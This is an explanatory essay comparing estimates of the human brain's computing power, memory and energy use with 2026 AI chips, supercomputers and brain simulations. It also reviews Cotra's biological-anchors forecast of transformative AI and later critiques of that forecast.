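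Assumptions about timing explain much of the remaining difference between estimates. Kurzweil's 1999 figure assumes that every connection performs 200 calculations a second, which is close to the fastest that neurons can fire. With an average of one spike a second, the same calculation gives 10^14 instead of 2 × 10^16. Sandberg and Bostrom update every element at least 1,000 times a second, including inactive synapses. Their lowest figure, 10^18, may also be a mistake. Carlsmith points out that it does not fit the method behind their other figures, which would give 10^19 (10^15 elements × 10 FLOP per element × 1,000 steps a second).

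The rest of the gap depends on how much of a neuron's detail matters. Kurzweil's upper bound allows 1,000 calculations per synaptic event to cover complicated interactions between inputs in the dendrites, while Carlsmith's low figure allows one. If single neurons are that complicated, the lower estimates in the table are probably all too small.

### How much one neuron computes

Beniaguev and colleagues produced the best-known evidence that single neurons are more complex than the units in artificial neural networks. They fed random spikes through 1,278 synapses into a detailed computer model of one large neuron from the cortex, then trained artificial neural networks to predict what the model neuron would do each millisecond. Many of the networks predicted poorly, but one with seven layers of 128 channels each accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the model neuron's voltage.

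Carlsmith calculated how much computation this network needs. Each layer takes input from 35 time steps, so the first layer does 1,278 × 35 × 128, or about 5.7 million, multiplications per millisecond. The other six layers do 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or about 3.4 million more. Rounded up, the total is 10 million multiplications per millisecond, or 10^10 per second. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the network needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Simulating 10^11 neurons this way would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

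Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. Their response to incoming chemicals depends on the voltage around them, so the effect of one input depends on the activity of nearby inputs. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Wright and colleagues make a related argument about weights. They suggest that human-level intelligence might need 10^15 weights, or even 10^18 or 10^21, because the brain has about 10^14 synapses and its neurons are more complex than artificial ones. They present this as a reasonable hypothesis and say they do not know whether it is true. The middle figure happens to fit Beniaguev's result, since giving each of 10^11 neurons its own network of about 9 million weights would take roughly 10^18 weights. Neurons of the same type could presumably share many of those weights.

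Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper limit, and they released their data so that others could look for a smaller network. Their network also predicts the voltage and the timing of each spike very precisely, and the rest of the brain may not need that precision.

Dario Amodei, who was also advising Open Philanthropy at the time, offered a more general argument from the shape of dendrites. A simple neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and compares the result with a threshold takes 1,010 FLOP to simulate, at 1 FLOP per addition and 10 for the threshold. If the neuron instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own threshold before passing the result on, it can do more interesting things, but the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there cannot be more thresholds than inputs, and even a threshold at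 every input would increase the computation only about elevenfold. However, the argument does not rule out an increase of a hundredfold or more if the program has to recalculate every threshold each millisecond, and not just when spikes arrive.

Predicting what a system will do can take far more computation than doing the system's job. Forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though a hurricane could not be used as one. A V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 ticks a second. Someone who did not know how it worked might count 1 FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate that it performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It actually performs 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

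The energy limit makes it hard to believe that the brain really does the equivalent of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The brain runs on 20 watts, which would leave only 10^-20 joules for each operation, about three times the minimum for erasing a single bit. Cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP, and the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 of these a second, so each molecule would have to power ten operations. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP. If he is right, the figure overstates what the brain computes by a factor of at least 100. A simulation of the brain could still need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s if nobody finds a shortcut.

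As a direct test, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a single living neuron a task that their seven-layer network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that neurons compute far more than simple estimates assume, but Christiano doubted that it would work. The study shows that a standard artificial neuron is a poor description of a real one, but it falls well short of showing that human-level AI needs the extra computation.

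### Machines in 2026

A machine's FLOP/s figure means little unless its precision is also given. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers takes much more circuitry than multiplying two 8-bit numbers, so the same chip can do far more operations per second at low precision. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, but neural networks usually run well on 16, 8 or even 4. Synapses store around five bits, so a comparison with them can reasonably use the lower precisions.

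Nvidia's B200, one of the main chips in AI data centres in 2026, is rated at about 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, twice that at 8 bits and four times that at 4 bits. Its 64-bit rating is only about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. It sells for roughly $30,000 to $40,000. El Capitan, the American supercomputer that ranked first in the world going into 2026, cost about $600 million and has reached 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 64 bits. It has reached nearly ten times that speed on a test that allows lower precision.

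The largest AI data centres draw around a gigawatt. A B200 needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so a gigawatt can power some 500,000 of them. Their combined peak is about 10^21 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 2 × 10^21 at 8 bits. Estimates of the cost of building such a site, including the chips, range from about $35 billion to $60 billion.

This table shows how many B200 chips, at $35,000 each, it would take to reach each of the main brain estimates at 16-bit precision.

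| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Chips | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | A twentieth of one | $1,600 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | Half of one | $16,000 |
| Carlsmith, top of the range | 10^17 | 44 | $1.6 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10^18 | 440 | $16 million |
| One deep network per neuron | 2 × 10^21 | 890,000 | $31 billion |
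| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10^22 | 4.4 million | $160 billion |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | 10^25 | 4.4 billion | $160 trillion |

By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing speed, cheap machines passed it some time ago. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that they would do so in the 2020s. A V100 already offered 10^14 FLOP/s for about $10,000 in 2020, so his hardware forecast was good. According to AI Impacts, Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million of ordinary hardware to reach 10^18 FLOP/s in 2042 at the earliest. In 2026, $1 million buys about a sixteenth of that speed.

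A single chip is therefore already faster than the brain if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match it, a single cabinet of 72 chips is if it takes 10^17, and El Capitan is if it takes 10^18. If every neuron needs its own deep network, only the very largest data centres come close, and only with 8-bit numbers. No single site can reach the electrophysiology figure. Wright and colleagues put the power demand of AI in data centres worldwide at 44 gigawatts. That is enough for about 5 × 10^22 FLOP/s if all of it went to B200s, so the world's AI hardware could run about five brains at the electrophysiology level, but not even one at the metabolome level.

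Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that one $35,000 chip can do enough arithmetic for a human mind, and about 90% likely that one of the largest data centres can. But these odds are based on peak ratings, which a chip reaches only when data arrive fast enough to keep all its arithmetic units busy.

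## Memory, data movement and energy

A chip keeps most of its numbers in memory, separate from its arithmetic units, so it has to fetch a weight before multiplying by it. A B200 can do about 4.6 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, but its fast memory delivers only about 8 × 10^12 of those numbers a second. The chip could do nearly 600 operations in the time it takes to fetch one number. Unless the program reuses each number hundreds of times, the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

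Language models run into this limit when they serve one person at a time. If a model has 100 billion 8-bit (one-byte) weights and uses each once per token, a B200 takes 12.5 milliseconds to read the weights and about 0.04 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, at two FLOP per weight. The chip's arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and it cannot generate more than 80 tokens a second. Companies reduce this idle time by serving hundreds of people at once, so that the chip uses each weight it fetches for everyone's next token. This greatly increases total output but does not speed up any individual answer.

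Engineers call this problem the memory wall, and it has been getting worse. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) cites estimates that every two years, peak FLOP/s has grown 3-fold, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, that compounds to about 59,000-fold for arithmetic, 110-fold for memory bandwidth and 29-fold for the links. Memory capacity has lagged too. El Capitan does about 42,000 times as many operations per second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

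The brain has no memory wall, because a synapse stores its strength in the same place where it applies it. Chip designers have copied this only on a small scale so far. Wright and colleagues report that programmable chips that calculate inside their memory hold fewer than 10^8 weights each. Intel's Hala Point, which keeps synapses close to the circuits that use them, has 128 billion synapses, about a thousandth as many as the brain. The start-up Taalas built a language model with 8 billion weights permanently into a chip. The chip generates about 10,000 tokens a second for one user, roughly ten times as fast as a graphics chip and on a tenth of the power. However, nobody can update its weights, and it still has to move the intermediate results that the model keeps for each conversation.

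### Room for the synapses

One byte is enough to store the five or so bits in a synapse's strength, so the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take up 100 to 1,000 terabytes (a terabyte is 10^12 bytes). Japan's science ministry lists a B200 as having 180 gigabytes of fast memory in its summary of supercomputer rankings, *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (MEXT, 2026). Storing the brain's synapses would therefore take about 560 to 5,600 B200s, which would cost $19 million to $194 million. By Carlsmith's central estimate, half of one B200 can do the brain's arithmetic, so storing the synapses takes at least a thousand times as many chips as the arithmetic does.

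Even this figure is too low for a faithful copy, which also has to record which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, several times as many as the synapse's strength takes. The brain does not store this information separately, because each axon runs to its target. Most artificial networks don't store it separately either. They connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, so a weight's position in the list shows which two units it joins.

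A machine that only has to do the brain's tasks may need much less memory. The largest language models have about 10^12 weights, which fit on six B200s at one byte per weight. Nobody knows how many synapses one weight can replace, so the memory requirement for human-level AI is about as uncertain as the FLOP/s requirement.

A model with 10^18 weights would be difficult to run because it would fill 5.6 million B200s, costing nearly $200 billion. Wright and colleagues argue that such a model would be impractical on ordinary computers, partly because reading it once at 10^12 bits a second would take 90 days. That is misleading, because one B200 reads its memory 64 times faster than that, and a large machine reads all its chips' memories at the same time, which takes about 22 milliseconds regardless of the number of chips.

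### Traversed edges per second

Spikes also have to get from one neuron to another. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, compared brains and computers only on this kind of communication, using Graph500, the network-search test behind AI Impacts' FLOP/s estimate. The computer starts at one point in a network, visits all its neighbours, then all of their neighbours, and so on. Its score is the number of links it follows per second, called traversed edges per second (TEPS). The computer does hardly any arithmetic and keeps jumping to unpredictable places in memory, so the score depends mostly on how fast it can move data.

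Grace estimated the brain's speed at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS), counting its 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses as the edges and assuming 0.1 to 2 spikes a second per neuron. The best machine of the time, the American supercomputer Sequoia, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. By this estimate, the brain was between slightly slower than Sequoia and nearly 30 times faster.

The record is now 18 times higher, at 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS. Nvidia set it in November 2025 at a data centre in Dallas, using 8,192 H100s, the generation before the B200. The previous leader, Japan's Fugaku, had scored about 2 × 10^14 on the official Graph500 list. The Dallas machine was still first in June 2026, according to MEXT. Its score is above most of Grace's range for the brain but below the top.

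The comparison somewhat favors the machine. Its test network had 35 trillion edges, fewer than the brain has synapses, and following an edge does not involve applying a weight. Nvidia's software also combines many small messages into larger ones before sending them. A brain simulation can do this too, but only for as long as it can delay the spikes.

Prices have fallen much more slowly than Grace expected. In 2015, matching the brain's TEPS would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Grace guessed that prices would fall tenfold every four years, which would bring the cost down to $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, matching the brain at the Dallas machine's performance would cost $700 to $26,000 an hour, less than a sevenfold drop since 2015.

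### Brain-scale simulations

Simulating a whole brain is a harder test of hardware because the machine has to store the synapses, move the spikes and do the arithmetic at once. The test can be useful even if the simulated brain does not behave like a real one.

In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu and colleagues (2022) simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), from the same project, describes the neurons as "leaky integrate-and-fire" units with four types of synapse. Each unit represents a neuron as a single voltage that drifts back to its resting level between incoming spikes and resets when the unit fires. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second.

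The amount of arithmetic can hardly explain why Lu's simulation was so slow. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond, so 86 billion of them need at most 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s to run in real time. At 7 spikes a second, about 3.3 × 10^14 spikes reach synapses each second, and even 10 FLOP per arriving spike would only double the total. Three B200s can do that many operations per second. Memory limited how many neurons each of Lu's graphics chips could hold, and the team had to place neurons carefully to reduce the traffic between chips.

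A 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex had far fewer neurons but much more detail. Researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle divided each of nearly 10 million neurons into hundreds of compartments with their own voltages, and ran the model on Fugaku. GeekWire (2025) reported that each simulated second took at most 32 seconds to run. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute said that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time. He also thought a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, though a realistic model would need much more data.

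The largest simulation so far, described in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), ran on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. It had 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, twice as many synapses as Lu's model. The neurons were again simple integrate-and-fire units, and the synapses could not change through learning. The main computation took about 2,900 seconds, but Feng and colleagues do not say how long a period of brain activity it simulated.

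| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Detail of each neuron | Machine | Seconds per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, human brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | One voltage | 14,012 graphics chips | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | Up to 32 |
| Feng and colleagues, human brain | 86 billion | 100 trillion | One voltage | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not given |

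Both simulations used very little of their supercomputers' arithmetic capacity. The mouse simulation ran at an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 1.5% of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used (the separate computers that make up the machine). Feng's simulation ran at 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or about 1.1%. Other programs that mostly move data do no better. For example, LineShine reaches about 1% of its usual benchmark speed on HPCG, a standard test meant to resemble real scientific work.

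Feng and colleagues attribute the program's running time to memory access and communication. When a spike arrives, the processor has to look up the synapses it affects, which point to neurons scattered across memory, and then does only a little arithmetic for each. Sending spikes between processors is also inefficient. On average, each of the program's processes sent spikes to about 19,000 others, in messages of 357 bytes. The network's links work best with messages of several thousand bytes, so messages that small would use only about 4% of the links' capacity.

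A message crosses one link of LineShine's network in about a microsecond, a thousandth of the duration of a spike. A machine whose signals are much faster than the brain's can still be slow to simulate it, because many signals have to share each link, while every neuron has its own axon. Feng's software takes advantage of the time real spikes take to arrive. It holds simulated spikes back, bundles those going in the same direction, and still delivers them on schedule. This made the whole simulation 59% to 262% faster than standard methods.

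The program can also save memory by regenerating synapses from a random-number formula each time a neuron fires, instead of storing them. In a smaller test, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method works only because the model's synapses are random and never change. A machine simulating a brain that has learned something would have to store the synapses, because they do not follow from a formula.

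### How much hardware a brain emulation needs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the hardware needed for brain emulation, which copies a brain's workings. Their simplest case uses integrate-and-fire neurons. A more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments, follows the currents through its membrane, and lets synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use. Neither includes long-term learning, so the emulated brain could not form new memories.

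According to the research summarized online in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, fits on one modern graphics chip. The summary gives figures for larger brains, which are converted here into numbers of Nvidia B200 chips.

| Brain | Memory | B200s to hold it | FLOP/s | B200s to compute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 to 2 terabytes | 6 to 12 | 5 to 10 × 10^15 | 3 to 5 |
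| Human | 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes | 5,600 to 16,700 | 10^19 | 4,300 |

Simulating either brain takes more chips for memory than for arithmetic, assuming the chips run at their full rated speed. More efficient software makes the difference much larger. The FLOP/s figures assume that the program updates every neuron and synapse about every tenth of a millisecond. Updating synapses only when a spike arrives could cut the computing a hundredfold or more, to perhaps 43 B200s for a human brain, but the program would still have to store every synapse. This supports Zanichelli and colleagues' finding that memory capacity and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing power does.

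Feng's simulation gives similar figures. It needed at least 4,608 of LineShine's nodes, which together have about 2,650 terabytes of memory. Most of that is ordinary memory, which is slower than a B200's. El Capitan has 5,400 terabytes of fast memory, so at least one existing machine could hold a simulation of a human brain at this level of detail. The Allen Institute expects a human emulation to take roughly an entire data centre.

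These figures weaken the claim that hardware is already sufficient, but only if the goal is to copy a brain cheaply. The necessary memory exists, and a government or large company could afford it.

### Twenty watts

LineShine, still the world's fastest ranked supercomputer in November 2026 (TOP500, 2026), draws 42.2 megawatts, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*. That is as much power as 2.1 million brains use at 20 watts each.

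The gap in energy per operation is much smaller, and its size depends on how much the brain computes. A B200 does about 10^12 FLOP per joule at 16-bit precision, including the energy used for cooling and networking. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about 40 times as many as the chip. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain would be about 4,000 times as efficient as the chip. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the chip would be twice as efficient as the brain.

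In a data centre, the energy gap makes a system more expensive to run but doesn't change its answers. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the share of a B200 that provides 10^15 FLOP/s uses about 870 watts, or 9 cents of electricity an hour. If the system also had to keep 10^14 to 10^15 weights in fast memory, it would need 560 to 5,600 chips, which would draw 1.1 to 11 megawatts and use $110 to $1,100 of electricity an hour. That is more than most people earn in an hour, but within what companies already spend on computing.

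Each mind would need less power if many copies shared the same weights, as a chatbot's users do. Even 560 B200s can do enough arithmetic to run more than 1,000 copies at 10^15 FLOP/s each, which brings the power per copy back to around 870 watts. This works only while the copies' weights stay the same. If each copy learned different things, the machine would have to store their differences as well.

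Energy does limit how many such systems could exist. The 44 gigawatts that AI data centres draw worldwide would be enough for about 50 million minds that share weights, but only 4,000 to 40,000 that each need a separate store of 10^14 to 10^15 weights. The cost of energy can also affect ability indirectly. Wright and colleagues suggest that power may already limit the size of the models companies offer, in which case cheaper computation would allow better answers.

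Hardware does limit what phones and robots can run. Wright and colleagues note that the best current models need more power, computing and memory than these devices have. A typical 15 watt-hour phone battery would last about a minute at 870 watts. Phones and robots can use a model in a data centre instead, but then they need a reliable connection and have to wait for the reply.

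## The computing power needed for learning

A machine fast enough to run a human-level system may be far too slow to train one. Carlsmith thinks half of one Nvidia B200 chip can probably do the brain's arithmetic, so someone who already had the right weights might only need to add memory. But someone has to find those weights first, through training. Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4. As of September 2026, this was the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI models and chips. A single B200 running at its full 16-bit rating would need nearly 7,000 years to do that much computation.

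### A human lifetime in FLOP

Human learning can be measured on the same scale. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, does 10^24 FLOP in total. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain's speed gives a 30-year total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The table compares it with later models, using figures from Epoch AI.

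| Model | Training FLOP | Human lifetimes, at 10^24 FLOP each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 10^23 | A tenth |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 |
| Grok 3, 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

Even if a lifetime of human learning takes 10^26 FLOP, xAI used five times that much to train Grok 4. Companies seldom publish figures for their newest models, but some have probably used more. According to Epoch AI, one data centre already had the computing power of 200,000 H100 chips in February 2025. Running at 40% of its 8-bit peak for three months, it would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 13 lifetimes at 10^26 FLOP each.

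Machines also need far more experience than people do. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculated that GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 10,000 lifetimes of play to learn the game StarCraft, and OpenAI's program for the game Dota needed 200.

Data and computation have to be measured separately, though. GPT-3 was trained on 100 lifetimes of text with a tenth of a lifetime's computation, so for each second's worth of reading it did about a thousandth of the arithmetic a brain does in a second. The models of 2025 have used well over a lifetime's worth of computation as well, and they still fall short of doing nearly all the mental work that people do.

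### A poor method or an unfair comparison

People who think only the architecture is missing can cite these numbers. Children become capable adults on about 10^24 FLOP and a tiny fraction of the text used to train language models, so a much better way of learning must exist. A gigawatt data centre, with a peak of about 10^21 FLOP/s, could do that much computing in 17 minutes. Hardware from years ago would have been enough if engineers had known how to make a machine learn as a child does.

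The other reading is that evolution produced the newborn brain through a very long search. Cotra suggests that babies may start with some grasp of faces, the structure of language, and how solid objects behave. A fair comparison would then have to include the computation evolution used to produce a brain that learns so well.

Cotra roughly estimated that total. Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, or 10^16 seconds. For most of that time the typical ancestor was tiny, so Cotra treated the whole population as 10^21 animals the size of a nematode worm, each doing 10^4 FLOP/s. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP. The same data centre would need about 3 trillion years to perform that many operations.

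Engineers surely need far less computation than evolution used. By this count, Grok 4's training equals 50 seconds of evolution. Cotra makes the same point about AlphaStar, whose training equaled less than one second. If matching evolution's results took as much computation as evolution used, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as an early jellyfish. Natural selection is also an inefficient way to search. Populations grow as large as their surroundings can support, and survival is a noisy test of a brain because many animals die from bad luck rather than worse brains.

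The genome a newborn inherits is also quite compact, at about 750 megabytes. That is less than a thousandth of the size of the largest language models' weights, and only part of the genome concerns the brain. This favours the view that AI lacks a better design, because the missing design could be short, though still very hard to find. Cotra doubted that researchers would find it soon, since they would have to work out how the genome builds a brain or invent something equally good.

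Inefficient learning may not matter much commercially, because a company can train a model once and copy it to millions of users, whereas every person has to learn from scratch. A system that could do the work of thousands of people would be well worth training, even if it took five hundred lifetimes of computing. Someone would still have to own a computer large enough to train it, so hardware would still limit anyone who relied on today's methods.

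### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with nature like these, which she called "biological anchors", to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. By this she meant, roughly, AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%, a test of economic effect rather than of matching people task by task. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody would be able to afford it.

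Most of the weight went on a neural network about the size of a brain. Its training cost is a product of three numbers:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the arithmetic the model does for each second of experience. Cotra set it at 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she expected human designs to be less efficient than natural ones. H, the horizon, is the number of seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the weights improved the model. D is the number of examples, which grows almost in proportion to the number of weights. Judging by the networks of the time, a model doing 10^16 FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10^14 weights.

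Suppose the model needs one example per weight. If it gets useful feedback every second, as a program that predicts the next word does, training takes 10^16 × 1 × 3 × 10^14 = 3 × 10^30 FLOP. If the feedback takes a year to arrive, as it might for a program learning to run a business, the horizon H is about 3 × 10^7 seconds and the total is about 10^38 FLOP. Cotra's medians, which allow for uncertainty in the inputs, range from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. She named the horizon as her biggest source of uncertainty.

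She then gave each anchor a probability of being roughly right. The genome figure in this table again assumes one example per weight.

| Anchor | What it supposes | Training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Machines need about 1,000 times a lifetime's computing | 10^27 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many weights as the genome has bytes, feedback after years | 10^33 | 10% |
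| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | Between 10^31 and 10^38 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | Feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computing as all ancestral nervous systems did | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Even evolution's total is too little | Above 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra says she chose the thousandfold increase in the lifetime anchor "somewhat arbitrarily". She based it partly on a comparison by Paul Christiano, who found that human inventions tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts, but only 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run. Even with the increase, Cotra thought the lifetime anchor was unlikely, because AlphaStar had cost about $1 million to train and she expected that companies would already have spent far more if a few hundred million dollars could buy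 transformative AI.

To turn FLOP into dates, Cotra forecast effective compute, which is the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods and data. If a company uses twice as much computing and its methods need half as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown fourfold. She forecast how much companies would spend, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how fast methods would improve. In the 2022 article *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra (2022) put the 2020 forecast's median at about 2050, but by then she had moved her own estimate to about 2040.

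### Whether a brain can date AI at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that no comparison with biology can be used to predict when AI will arrive. He thinks the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. In his view, only the first of these can be graphed. He argues that the brain is a single data point about what evolution needed, and that engineers will not build minds the way evolution did.

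Yudkowsky compares computation to energy. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks brains and AI systems use computation as differently as they use energy. He also cites Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations a second by about 2010 and that human-level AI would come with them. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not come with them. Later forecasters instead estimated the computation used by evolution or needed for training, and Yudkowsky thinks they repeated Moravec's mistake with a different number.

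Yudkowsky also argued that such forecasts, because they start from today's methods, will tend to overestimate the computing needed. Knowledge mostly accumulates, so the methods of twenty years from now will probably need less computing than the most efficient ones known today. Cotra did allow for better methods, by assuming that the computing needed for a given result halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that this implied a fiftyfold gain in efficiency between 2006 and 2021, so 2006 techniques with fifty times the computing should have matched the AI of 2021. He found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers.

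The energy comparison is too harsh. Language models have improved fairly predictably as companies put more computing into training them, and nobody has found a similar rule for watts. This makes FLOP worth counting, but it doesn't show that an estimate based on a brain, a lifetime or a genome gives the amount of computing at which human-level AI appears.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, defends a more modest use of the method. He accepts most of the specific criticisms but thinks the anchors can still set limits on the date. Although the lifetime and evolution totals are a factor of 10^17 apart, effective compute grows exponentially, and at the 3.6-fold annual growth that Cotra expected, it would cross that range in about 31 years. Even very loose limits on FLOP can therefore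 help narrow the range of dates, provided the growth continues.

### What the forecast got wrong

Alexander revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026. He thinks Cotra correctly expected AI to advance mainly through bigger training runs in giant data centres, but got the growth rates wrong, which made her date about twenty years too late.

The figures come from John Crox's 2025 assessment of a successor to Cotra's model. Tom Davidson built the successor in 2023 to account for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared both models' inputs with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical computing also happened to grow 3.6-fold, and better methods multiplied that by about three.

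Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. Her forecast for physical computing was much closer, since her numbers imply that she expected it to grow about 2.8-fold. Her underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth, measured by how much each error multiplies the annual growth. Most of the rest arose because companies also trained their models for longer each year, which neither Cotra nor Davidson had included.

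Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on one study, in which Hernandez and Brown retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a 2012 classifier. The best 2019 design needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet, a gain of about 70% a year. Cotra used a lower rate because she expected slower progress on a broad goal than on a narrow test that many researchers were trying to beat. But Alexander cites later research that found methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's. Cotra had warned readers that she had "spent the least time" on this part of the model.

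Small differences in annual growth have large effects over a long period. Alexander puts the gap at a factor of about 10^12. Closing it takes 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander also argues that the odder anchors did little harm, because the low and high ones roughly cancel out and a forecast that uses only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date. A published rebuttal rejects this defense, arguing that if a procedure produces one meaningless estimate, nobody should trust its others just because they look more reasonable. It considers the evolution estimate meaningless because most of the total comes from worms that had no bearing on how humans evolved. That criticism of the evolution anchor is fair, but the brain-sized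 networks, which carry 65% of the weight, rest on separate assumptions and have to be judged on those.

The rebuttal also disputes Alexander's claim that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. Since 2024, companies have improved their models by letting them generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. Earlier numbered versions of GPT had each used about a hundred times as much training computation as the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, but it was still a large advance. Alexander considers this change real but too small to upset a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude.

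Some evidence supports the rebuttal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute in the main phase of training grows more than tenfold a year. It also cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements made after that phase, including better use of reasoning, contribute a further factor of three a year. If so, the total growth was more than thirtyfold a year, and Cotra's model omitted a factor as large as algorithmic progress. However, longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive, so companies cannot keep extending it at the same rate.

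Alexander notes that the corrected date of 2030 matches what many forecasters now expect, but this does little to confirm the anchors, which can only be tested as training runs reach them. If methods improved threefold a year for the five years after Cotra's report, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP were equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020. That is 100 times the lifetime anchor's median, so the lifetime anchor now looks too low, as Cotra suspected. The brain-sized network with a short horizon would need about 100 times more computing power than Grok 4. At growth of 10.7-fold a year, training runs would reach that level in 2027 and the level for the long-horizon version in 2034.

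### How fast computing is growing now

Whether growth can stay that fast depends partly on the supply of chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when companies were rushing to buy Nvidia's new H100, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

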